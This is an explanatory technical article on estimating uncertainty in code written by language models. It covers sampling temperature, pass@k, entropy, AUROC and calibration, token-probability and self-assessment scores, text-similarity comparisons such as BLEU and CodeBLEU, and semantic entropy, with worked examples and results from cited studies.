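# Estimating uncertainty in language model outputs, and how well it tracks functional correctness

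## The problem: judging a program when nothing can check it

Uncertainty estimation for language models means assigning a number to a model's output that tracks how likely the output is to be wrong. A language model learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, such as a request for a Python function. The function it returns usually looks competently written but may not do what the person wanted, and often there is no test, older version of the program, or formal specification to check it against.

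One family of methods generates several programs from the same model for the same request and measures how much they disagree. The amount of disagreement becomes an uncertainty score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. This approach suits programs better than essays, because anyone can run two programs on the same input and see whether the outputs match. Some methods compare outputs this way, while others compare the programs' wording or use a second model to judge whether they mean the same thing.

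### Why one request yields different programs

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts these numbers into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to them. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Because later tokens depend on earlier ones, an early draw can change the rest of the program. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) counts both a renamed variable and an entirely different algorithm as ordinary results of sending the same prompt twice.

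Temperature is the setting that controls how much the samples vary. As He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, set it out, the model divides each logit $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ before converting to probabilities:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, which is the form used in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025). Suppose a model is about to write a comparison sign and gives `>` a probability of 0.7 and `>=` a probability of 0.3. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. At 0.5 they become 0.84 and 0.16, and at 2 they become 0.60 and 0.40. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1, so ten requests would in principle return the same program ten times. Methods that measure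 disagreement between samples therefore need a temperature above zero.

Some models no longer let users set the temperature. For example, the documentation for OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, lists temperature among the parameters that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Users can still ask such a model the same question ten times, but they cannot choose how much the answers vary.

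### What counts as correct

A program is functionally correct if it meets its specification. Researchers used to judge a generated program by comparing its text with a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's early code model Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued that this method cannot account for the many differently written programs that compute the same function. They scored Codex's programs by BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, and the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily on the tasks they plotted. So they judged programs by running them on unit tests, which pair an input with the output it should produce.

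The usual summary of such tests is pass@1, the share of tasks on which one sampled program passes all of them. For a single task, pass@1 is the chance that a sample passes. If $c$ out of $n$ sampled programs pass, the estimate is simply $c/n$. Chen and colleagues also used the more general pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples passes, and estimated it for each task as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

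where the fraction is the chance that $k$ programs picked from the $n$ are all failures.

Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one sample each, but its chance of passing varied widely between tasks. It was 0.9 on a task to add one to every element of a list, 0.17 on one to sum the odd elements in even positions, and 0.005 on one to invert a given string encoding. An uncertainty score has to reflect such differences without using the tests.

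Four benchmarks (fixed collections of tasks with tests) recur in the research:

- HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python tasks with 7.7 tests each on average.
- MBPP, or Mostly Basic Programming Problems, comes from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*: 974 short Python tasks by crowd workers, three tests each, of which the researchers checked and edited 426 by hand.
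- LiveCodeBench, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collects problems from programming contests, about 17 tests each, and records their release dates so that researchers can test a model only on problems newer than its training data.
- BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks across 139 Python libraries, by the count in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), and 5.6 tests per task according to *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025).

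These collections are ageing. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, classes HumanEval and MBPP as saturated because nearly every current model passes them. The latest release of LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems and stops at April 2025, so models with later training data may have seen any of them. Both problems make uncertainty scores harder to evaluate. When a model passes almost everything, there are few wrong programs on which to test a score. And a model that saw a problem in training may reproduce a remembered solution in all ten of ten samples, which is poor evidence of how its samples behave on new problems.

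Tests also only approximate correctness. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a ChatGPT program meant to list the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It passed every HumanEval test, although its last step turned the sorted list into a set, which lost the order. Tests still miss errors on newer and larger tasks. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before.

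### The missing oracle

An oracle is any means of determining the right output, such as a reference program or a set of tests with expected outputs. Benchmarks include one, but ordinary work often lacks one because, as He and colleagues note, tests rarely exist before someone has implemented the function. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the code may be impractical to run because it depends on software that is not installed, queries a private database, or has no safe environment to run in.

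Even with a reference program, no general procedure can decide whether another program gives the same output on every possible input. This follows from Rice's theorem. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a weaker quantity that can be estimated, the probability that a sampled program and the reference differ on an input drawn from typical use.

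An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how much an oracle helps. They used Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. With one sample per task, it solved 37.7% of HumanEval. When the researchers generated a hundred samples per task and used the tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When they chose without the tests, taking the sample with the highest average token log-probability, it solved 44.5%. So for about a third of the tasks, the hundred samples included a correct program, but choosing by log-probability missed it.

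A model can write the tests as well, but each test needs an expected output, which the model also has to supply. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports an experiment on programs from five models. The researchers provided inputs that trigger the fault and an explicit description of the intended behaviour, but the corrected test suites still caught at most about 30% of the faults. Tools that derive their tests from existing code have a worse problem, as *On the risk of coding before testing* points out, because they assume the code's current behaviour is correct. If the code has a bug, their tests will require the buggy behaviour.

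Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. One of their solutions was differential testing, which runs several programs written to the same specification on the same inputs and compares their outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one program has a bug, even if nobody knows the right output. As He and colleagues note, the method has a track record on compilers and database systems, where independent implementations already existed. A language model can generate more implementations on request, but because they come from a single source, they may share a mistake, and comparing their outputs won't reveal it.

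### Uncertainty and mere variety

To measure disagreement one needs a measure of spread, and the standard choice is Shannon entropy. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain. A fair coin has entropy 0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 with logarithms to base 2. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the values are 0.61 and 0.88. The maximum for $n$ outcomes is $\log n$, reached when all are equally likely. Papers differ in the base they use, so entropies from two papers may need converting before they can be compared.

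The entropy formula does not specify what counts as one outcome, and for programs the result depends heavily on that choice. Suppose four samples compute the same function, but one uses a loop, one uses a filter, and two use different variable names. The entropy is log 4, or 1.39, if each text counts as a separate outcome with probability 1/4, but it is 0 if programs that compute the same function count as one outcome. The variation among the texts reflects the many good ways to write the program, not uncertainty about what the program should do. Bouchard and colleagues likewise warn that surface disagreement among samples does not necessarily indicate uncertainty.

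Methods deal with this by sorting the samples into groups of equivalent answers, which many papers call clusters, and measuring the spread over the groups. Merging outcomes can lower entropy but never raise it, so the score depends heavily on the sorting rule. If the rule merges too little, differences in style count as uncertainty, and if it merges too much, the score misses real uncertainty.

Correct programs can also differ in behaviour. If a task asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to a target, two correct programs may return different pairs. If it asks for the average of a list without mentioning empty lists, one program may return zero for an empty list and another may raise an error, and the request doesn't specify which is right. Jain and colleagues left problems with several correct answers out of LiveCodeBench because such problems can't be graded with input and output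 examples. When a task has exactly one right output per input, a difference in behaviour means at least one program is wrong, but a user's own request may allow more than one right output.

### How to tell whether a score works

A good uncertainty score is higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Suppose three correct answers have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.4 and 0.9. Of the six pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, five are in the right order, because 0.9 exceeds all three correct scores and 0.4 exceeds all but 0.5. AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A score unrelated to correctness gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.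 Some papers, including one by Bouchard and colleagues, report confidence instead, where a high score means the answer is probably correct. AUROC is then the probability that the correct answer gets the higher score, and its value is the same.

AUROC needs a yes-or-no label for each answer. Sometimes the quantity of interest is a matter of degree, such as the share of samples that fail on a task, and then researchers use a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line:

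$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the values' ranks, so only their order matters. Both correlations range from −1 to 1. If four tasks have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and failure rates of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, both measures rank the tasks in the same order, so Spearman's correlation is 1. Pearson's is 0.82 because the points do not lie on a straight line.

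Valentin and colleagues compute Spearman's correlation across tasks, to see whether more disagreement goes with more error, and across 16 language models, to see whether disagreement ranks the models in the same order as pass@1. A score could rank models well and still be a poor guide to which program to distrust.

A confidence score is calibrated if its values match the observed accuracy, so that about 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Good calibration does not imply good ordering. If a model is right on 60% of tasks, a score that is always 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

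### An example: counting ages

For example, a model might be asked to write a function that takes a list of ages and returns how many are strictly greater than 60. Of ten sampled programs, six count the ages greater than 60 (group A), three count the ages of 60 or more (group B), and one always returns 0 (group C). The six programs in group A may not share a single line of text, even though they do the same thing.

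To compare behaviour, one runs all ten on a few probe inputs, which are inputs with no expected outputs attached. Here there are five:

| Probe input | A: greater than 60 (six samples) | B: 60 or more (three samples) | C: always 0 (one sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [61, 30] | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| [60, 75] | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| [20] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [90, 80, 10] | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| [65] | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column is an execution signature, the list of a program's outcomes on the probe inputs. A and B differ on only one of the five inputs, the one that contains an age of exactly 60. Without that input, the nine programs in A and B would have had the same signature. C differs from both A and B on four inputs and matches them on [20], where 0 happens to be right.

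Someone with an oracle can see that group A is correct and estimate pass@1 for this task as 6/10. If the served answer, the one program the user gets to see, is a random pick from the ten, it is wrong with probability 0.4. Someone without an oracle has the same table and no way to read off which column is right. The table still establishes that the ten programs cannot all be correct, and the methods try to turn that evidence into a usable number. The work goes in this order:

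1. **Sample.** Ask the model for several programs for the same task.
2. **Compare.** Decide which programs agree, by wording, by judged meaning or by their outputs on probe inputs.
3. **Score.** Turn the pattern of agreement into one uncertainty score for the task or for the served answer.
4. **Test the score.** On benchmark tasks, where an oracle exists, measure how well high scores pick out wrong programs.
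5. **Act.** On new tasks, where no oracle exists, use the score to decide whether to show the served answer, withhold it, replace it with another sample or send it back for repair.

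## The cheap signals: token probabilities, stated confidence and similar wording

Some uncertainty scores take almost no extra compute. A model computes a probability for every token it writes, and those probabilities are enough to calculate a score. Asking the model to state its confidence takes one more short request. Comparing the wording of several samples takes more compute, because the model has to generate them, but it doesn't require running any code. Most of these scores measure confidence, and subtracting the value from 1 turns it into an uncertainty score.

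### Scores from token probabilities

Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gave token $j$ the probability $p_j$. Their product, the probability of the whole answer, shrinks with every token, so a long correct program can score far below a short wrong one. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, worked with programs of about 200 tokens, and some of their products were too small for the computer to represent. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, called the length-normalised sequence probability:

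$$\mathrm{LNSP} = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\Big)^{1/L}$$

Some papers use the ordinary average instead, which reacts less to one very low value. Minimum token probability ignores everything except the lowest value:

$$\mathrm{MTP} = \min_j \, p_j$$

The ages example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model writes `return sum(1 for age in ages if age >= 60)`, which belongs to the wrong group B. Counting each word, number and symbol as one token, the line has 13 tokens. If the model gave `>=` a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99, the length-normalised probability is 0.90, the ordinary average is 0.94 and the minimum is 0.3. If the model had drawn the correct `>`, with probability 0.7, the length-normalised probability would have been 0.96 and the minimum 0.7. In a program of 200 tokens with the same single point of doubt, the length-normalised probabilities of the wrong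 and right versions are 0.984 and 0.988, which are nearly equal because the token that decides whether the program is correct is averaged with 199 others.

Entropy gives another measure of doubt at each position. Because a model's vocabulary is large, Bouchard and colleagues use only the $K$ most probable tokens at position $j$. They rescale these probabilities to sum to 1, written $\tilde p_{j,k}$, and compute

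$$\mathrm{TE}_K(j) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde p_{j,k} \log \tilde p_{j,k}$$

Dividing the entropy by $\log K$ and subtracting the result from 1 gives what they call token negentropy, which is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all $K$ are equally likely. The score for an answer is either the average over all positions or the minimum, which comes from the position with the highest entropy. At the comparison sign in the example, with $K=2$, the entropy is 0.61 and the negentropy 0.12, whichever sign the model writes. High entropy therefore marks a position where the model could have written a different token, while token probability also depends on which token it wrote.

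A token's low probability may have nothing to do with correctness. A model might give `age`, `a` and `x` similar probabilities as a variable name, and the lowest token probability in the output could easily be there. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores meant to reduce this problem. One averages the lowest few token probabilities. The other gives more weight to tokens that later tokens attend to strongly, on the theory that uncertainty about an influential token is more likely to matter.

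Lin and colleagues tested these scores with 14 models on bug repair, vulnerability repair and edits requested by code reviewers. The plain minimum token probability still matched accuracy most closely. They had expected the lowest-probability tokens to matter here, since most tokens in a revision are trivial choices and a few edits decide whether it is correct. That argument is weaker for a program written from scratch, where more tokens involve real decisions.

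### Asking the model about its own answer

A model can also assess an answer after writing it. For the score known as P(True), one shows the model the task $x$ and its answer $y$, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads off the probability of the token "True":

$$P(\text{True}) = p(\text{"True"} \mid x, y)$$

Some of the probability may go to other spellings of "True" and "False" or to unrelated tokens. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, therefore also tried dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If those probabilities are 0.45 for "True" and 0.15 for "False", the adjusted score is 0.75.

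*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "P(True)" for a different quantity, the share of sampled programs that pass the real tests. Computing that share requires an oracle, so its high correlation with correctness in their study is not evidence for the self-assessment described here.

Stated confidence, often called verbalized confidence, is a confidence level that the model writes as text. Bouchard and colleagues offered six levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and converted the reply to a number between 0 and 1. Stated confidence is available from any model that returns text, whereas P(True) and the scores in the previous part need token probabilities. Many providers withhold these, so Sharma and David could not use OpenAI's newest models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that users and software agents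 normally see only the text, so they depend on stated confidence even where token probabilities are better calibrated. Good calibration on either measure does not guarantee good calibration on the other.

A model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), earlier studies found that models without special training use only a few values on the confidence scale, and that these values separate right from wrong answers less well than the models' token probabilities do. If a model writes "90%" after eight of ten answers, the score doesn't help a reader decide which of the eight to check first.

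Newer training methods have not removed the problem on their own. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that, for models trained with reinforcement learning, stated confidence usually performs worse than token probabilities. Developers can add calibration to the training objective, for example by rewarding a model when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Results for one model's stated confidence may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

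### Likely tokens in a wrong program

If a model misreads the task or picks the wrong algorithm in its first line, the rest of the program can still follow quite predictably from it. An incorrect function that counts ages of 60 or more has the same loop, counter and return statement as a correct one, and all of these are common in training data. Multiplying the token probabilities does not check the finished program against the request. *CALIBER* (2026) notes more generally that token probabilities concern the prediction of tokens, whereas the user wants to know about the whole answer. *CODE-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mismatch between the token and the problem.

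Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, an open model, on writing functions, completing lines in real Python projects and repairing one-line bugs. Codex's probabilities for single tokens were well calibrated, which is unsurprising because it was trained to predict them. Probabilities for whole lines were less well calibrated. Among completions with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed the projects' tests. One faulty line, meant to clear a list of jobs by tag, had an average of 91%.

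The original version of the ages example comes from Sharma and David. The models had to count the passengers strictly older than 60, given strings that each held a passenger's phone number, gender, age and seat. Three correct programs from GPT-3.5 had log-probabilities of −585, −582 and −624. Three wrong ones from CodeGen, an older open model, had −443, −850 and −918. The most probable of the six was wrong because it took the age from the first three digits of the phone number. Six programs from two models are weak evidence, but probability also tracked correctness poorly on LiveCodeBench. There, the correlation between a model's probability for its top answer and the share of tests that answer passed was 0.17 for GPT-3.5 on easy problems, 0.11 on medium ones and 0.09 on hard ones. For CodeGen, tested only on easy problems, it was 0.02.

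If a score puts answers in a useful order but its values are too high, one can rescale it. Platt scaling does this by fitting a logistic curve to answers whose correctness is already known. With $p$ the original confidence, the rescaled value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \ln p + b)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. In the experiments of Spiess and colleagues it cut the average expected calibration error from 0.32 to 0.03. Much of that improvement is hollow. When a score carries no information, the best fit gives every answer the same value, the overall success rate $r$, and the calibration error falls to nearly zero.

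To expose such cases, they report a skill score, which compares the Brier score $B$ with that of someone who always predicts the success rate:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{r(1-r)}$$

A skill of 0 means no improvement on that constant guess, and 1 is perfect. Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. After rescaling, GPT-3.5's sequence probability reached 0.15 on HumanEval and 0.07 on MBPP, and its adjusted P(True) reached 0.14 and 0.11. Codex's adjusted P(True) reached only 0.03 and 0. Stated confidence never exceeded 0.02 for any model or task.

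Rescaling also needs an oracle to label the initial examples, and the fit may not carry over to new tasks. Spiess and colleagues found that rescaling could need more than 64 labelled examples before it helped. When they fitted the curve for sequence probability on line completion and applied it to writing functions, the average skill score dropped from 0.12 to −1.28, far worse than the constant guess.

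Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, tested whether token probabilities can identify the faulty lines within a program. They collected programs by GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, had stronger models repair the failures with as few changes as possible, and marked the changed lines as wrong. Across all the programs, minimum token probability separated wrong lines from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for Qwen, although it should be well suited to catching mistakes in a single token. In one GPT-4o program that shifts the digits of a number, for example, the only token that needed repair was a `>=`.

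Other signals did better on the same lines. Asking the model to rate each line gave 0.75 and 0.71. Drawing more samples and checking which parts of the program stayed the same gave 0.72 for both models. Probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, scored highest, at 0.78 and 0.83. But they have to be trained on labelled programs, and their scores for GPT-4o fell to between 0.55 and 0.67 on collections that were not in the training data.

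### Comparing samples as text

Three one-line versions of the ages function show what text comparison can and cannot detect. A1 and A2 are correct, and B1 wrongly includes people aged exactly 60:

```python
return sum(1 for age in ages if age > 60)          # A1
return sum(1 for age in ages if age >= 60)         # B1
return len(list(filter(lambda x: x > 60, ages)))   # A2
```

The simplest comparison is exact match, which counts two programs as equal only if their texts are identical. All three lines differ, so exact match puts each in its own group, even though A1 and A2 do the same thing.

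ROUGE-L gives partial credit. It finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both programs in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has length $\mathrm{LCS}$ and the programs have $|a|$ and $|b|$ tokens, a common version of the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}$$

BLEU looks at unbroken runs of one to four tokens. With $p_n$ the share of runs of length $n$ in one program that also occur in the other, it is

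$$\text{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\Big)$$

where BP is a penalty for a text shorter than its reference. A1 and B1 have 13 tokens each and share all but one, so the four shares are 12/13, 10/12, 8/11 and 7/10. A2 has 18 tokens and shares no run of three tokens with A1, which makes their BLEU zero.

| Pair | Same behaviour? | Exact match | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
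|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and B1 | No | No | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| A1 and A2 | Yes | No | 0.32 | 0 |

Both measures rank the pairs in the wrong order. They give the correct and the wrong program a high similarity score because only one character differs, and they give two correct programs a very low one.

CodeBLEU, a variant for programs, combines four parts in a weighted sum:

- the ordinary match of token runs, as in BLEU;
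- a second match that gives extra weight to the language's keywords, such as `for` and `return`;
- the share of matching pieces in the programs' syntax trees, which represent how expressions and statements nest;
- the share of matching links in their data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others.

The last two parts of CodeBLEU come closest to measuring meaning because they compare more than the surface text. Data flow, for example, can stay the same when variables are renamed. But these parts don't help separate A1 from B1. Their syntax trees have nearly the same shape, and their data flow is identical because changing `>` to `>=` doesn't affect where any variable's value comes from. Both parts therefore raise the similarity score for this pair.

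Embeddings take a different route. A neural network turns each program into a long list of numbers, a vector, and programs with similar vectors count as similar. The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A good embedding could place A1 and A2 close together despite their different words. It would also separate A1 from B1 only if changing a single operator moved the vector far enough. Ren and colleagues show how this can fail with FindMax and FindMin, two functions that go through a list in the same way but keep the largest and the smallest value, respectively. Their texts differ in little more than a `>` in one and a `<` in the other. The embedding model CodeBERT placed both in the same tight cluster, although they do opposite things.

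The crudest comparison uses length alone. Ren and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the samples' lengths by their mean, on the theory that a confident model writes solutions of similar length. A1 and B1 have the same number of tokens, so this measure cannot distinguish them, and A2 adds to the spread for no good reason.

The similarities between pairs of programs can also be combined into a single score in different ways. Bouchard and colleagues average the similarity between the served answer and each other sample, which gives a score for that answer. Averaging over all pairs instead gives a score for the whole task.

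### HonestCoder, an early combination

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs*, combined several of these comparisons in a system called HonestCoder. It draws 20 programs at temperature 1 and computes four similarities for each pair: a BLEU-like match of token runs, the share of common subtrees, the share of common data-flow links, and the cosine between embeddings. A weighted sum gives the similarity of the pair,

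$$\mathrm{Sim} = \alpha\,\mathrm{Sim}_{\text{text}} + \beta\,\mathrm{Sim}_{\text{syntax}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{Sim}_{\text{flow}} + \delta\,\mathrm{Sim}_{\text{embed}}$$

with weights tuned on tasks whose outcomes are known. The average over all pairs is the confidence score. If it falls below a threshold, HonestCoder shows a refusal instead of a program.

Li and colleagues tested it on Python and Java tasks with four open models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.64 to 0.74 on Python and 0.65 to 0.72 on Java. Average token probability had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.58 on Python and 0.52 to 0.59 on Java, and asking the model whether its code was correct did slightly worse. These small models often failed the tasks, so there were many wrong programs to detect.

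Combining four similarity measures added little to using BLEU alone. BLEU came within 2.5 percentage points of the combination for every model in both languages, and CodeBLEU within 2, while embeddings alone were up to 13 points behind on Java. Removing any one measure never lowered the score by more than 3 points, and in one case raised it slightly, although Li and colleagues conclude that all four contribute. Most of HonestCoder's advantage over token probabilities therefore came from drawing 20 samples and comparing them, rather than from combining the measures.

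The study also counted a task as solved if any of five programs, drawn at temperatures from 0 to 1, passed the tests, which is an easier standard than requiring a single answer to be correct. A model that solves a task once in five attempts gets the same label as one that solves it every time, although a user who sees only one program is much less likely to get a correct one from the first model.

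### A test on 1,711 problems

Bouchard and colleagues compared most of these signals under one set-up and labelled the served answer itself as correct or incorrect. They used 1,055 Python problems from LiveCodeBench, 386 Java problems from MultiPL-E's translation of MBPP, and 270 SQL problems from LiveSQLBench. The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 2.5. Each model wrote the served answer by always choosing the most probable token, then generated ten more samples at temperature 1. For Python and Java, an answer counted as correct if it passed all the tests.

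The table gives the range of AUROC over the five models, with the mean in parentheses.

| Signal | What it needs | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | Token probabilities | 0.58–0.76 (0.70) | 0.55–0.64 (0.60) |
| Minimum token probability | Token probabilities | 0.71–0.78 (0.75) | 0.60–0.71 (0.64) |
| Average token negentropy | Top-K probabilities | 0.58–0.78 (0.72) | 0.54–0.64 (0.58) |
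| Minimum token negentropy | Top-K probabilities | 0.77–0.80 (0.78) | 0.63–0.67 (0.65) |
| P(True) | One more request, with probabilities | 0.75–0.83 (0.80) | 0.53–0.69 (0.60) |
| Stated confidence | One more request | 0.60–0.80 (0.70) | 0.55–0.62 (0.59) |
| Embedding similarity | Ten more samples | 0.72–0.80 (0.76) | 0.61–0.65 (0.62) |
| CodeBLEU similarity | Ten more samples | 0.74–0.81 (0.78) | 0.66–0.69 (0.67) |

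Among the scores computed from a single set of token probabilities, minimum token negentropy was the most consistent, ranking best in 12 of 15 combinations of model and language when SQL is included. Scores that average over the whole program were much less reliable. On Python, length-normalised probability reached 0.76 for Gemini Flash-Lite but only 0.58 for Gemini Pro. This is consistent with the ages example, where one doubtful token has little effect on an average over many tokens.

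P(True) had the highest mean on Python but fell almost to chance on Java for two of the Gemini models, so testing it only on Python would have been very misleading. Stated confidence varied too, from 0.60 to 0.80 on Python, and was a weak signal on Java for every model. Rakasi and colleagues studied small models, of about 3 billion parameters or fewer, and found that average token entropy and stated confidence both correlated only weakly with passing the tests.

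CodeBLEU did surprisingly well for a measure that cannot distinguish A1 from B1. Its lowest Python result was 0.74, and on Java with Gemini Flash its 0.69 was higher than that of every other method in the study, including asking a second model whether programs were equivalent. Wording must therefore carry information about correctness. This is probably because an uncertain model's samples seldom differ by only a single operator. A model tends to write close variations of one standard solution on a routine task, but when it has no dominant solution, its samples often differ in algorithm, and so in nearly everything else. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues found that samples resembled each other more on tasks that the model could solve.

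Every signal did worse on Java than on Python. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's class declarations and type annotations limit how much samples can differ. That would explain the drop for CodeBLEU. It could also explain part of the drop for averages of token probability, since boilerplate adds many near-certain tokens. They did not test the idea separately. The Java problems also came from a different collection, so the language may not be the only cause.

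The calibration results show that the best signal depends on the metric. Gemini Pro solved 91% of the Python problems. Its length-normalised probability had an expected calibration error of only 0.015, but its AUROC was 0.58, which made it close to useless for picking out the failures. Its minimum token probability had a calibration error of 0.82 and an AUROC of 0.76. The minimum is therefore the better signal for choosing the riskiest tenth of the programs to review, even though its values are far from the true chance of success.

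How well similarity in wording predicts failure depends on the model and the task. Ren and colleagues drew 100 samples per task from each of eight models, grouped them by similar wording with ROUGE-L and computed the entropy over the groups. They checked whether this entropy identified tasks on which none of the 100 samples passed. On HumanEval, the AUROC ranged from 0.41 to 0.85 across models. On translation between programming languages, it was below 0.5 for all eight models, so wording tended to vary more on tasks where at least one sample passed.

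## Grouping answers by meaning: entailment models and model judges

Researchers working on factual questions ran into the weakness of text comparison before those working on code. A model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris" or "It's Paris", and text comparison counts the two as a disagreement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed grouping the answers by meaning before measuring their spread. They called this measure semantic entropy. Sharma and David later adapted it to programs, as did Bouchard and colleagues.

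### Semantic entropy on factual questions

The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same question, usually ten, and record the probability of each.
2. Test the answers for entailment, meaning whether one follows from another. Two answers belong to the same group only if each entails the other.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

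With $p(s \mid x)$ the probability of answer $s$ to question $x$, the probability of a group $c$ and the semantic entropy are

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with two possible sets of answers about the capital of France:

| Answers and their probabilities | Probabilities of the groups | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
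|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 0.5, Rome 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Paris 0.5, It's Paris 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Entropy over wordings is the same in both rows, although the model is much surer of its answer in the second.

The entailment test used DeBERTa-large, a fairly small language model with extra training on sentence pairs labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Its input included the question before each answer, because "Paris" by itself is not a statement and entails nothing. The test agreed with human labels on about 93% of 300 examples from one question set and about 95% of 300 from another. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense, its accuracy fell to 61%.

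The test runs in both directions because a precise answer entails a vaguer one, but not the reverse. For example, "on 1 October 1998" entails "in 1998". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports this pair among answers about the launch of a digital television service. The method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged the model as uncertain, although the difference probably didn't matter to the question.

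Testing every pair would be slow, so the procedure compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. This works if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A classifier that makes mistakes can break this rule, and then the groups depend on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged the problem but found it rarely mattered for short factual answers.

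The two papers estimate the entropy differently. The estimator printed in the 2023 paper averages $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over the groups without weighting them, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. For the second row of the table, it would give 1.20 instead of 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group probabilities to sum to 1 and weight each group by its probability, as in the formula above. They also introduced a discrete version for models whose token probabilities aren't available. It uses the share of sampled answers in group $c$ as $p(c \mid x)$, and it performed about as well.

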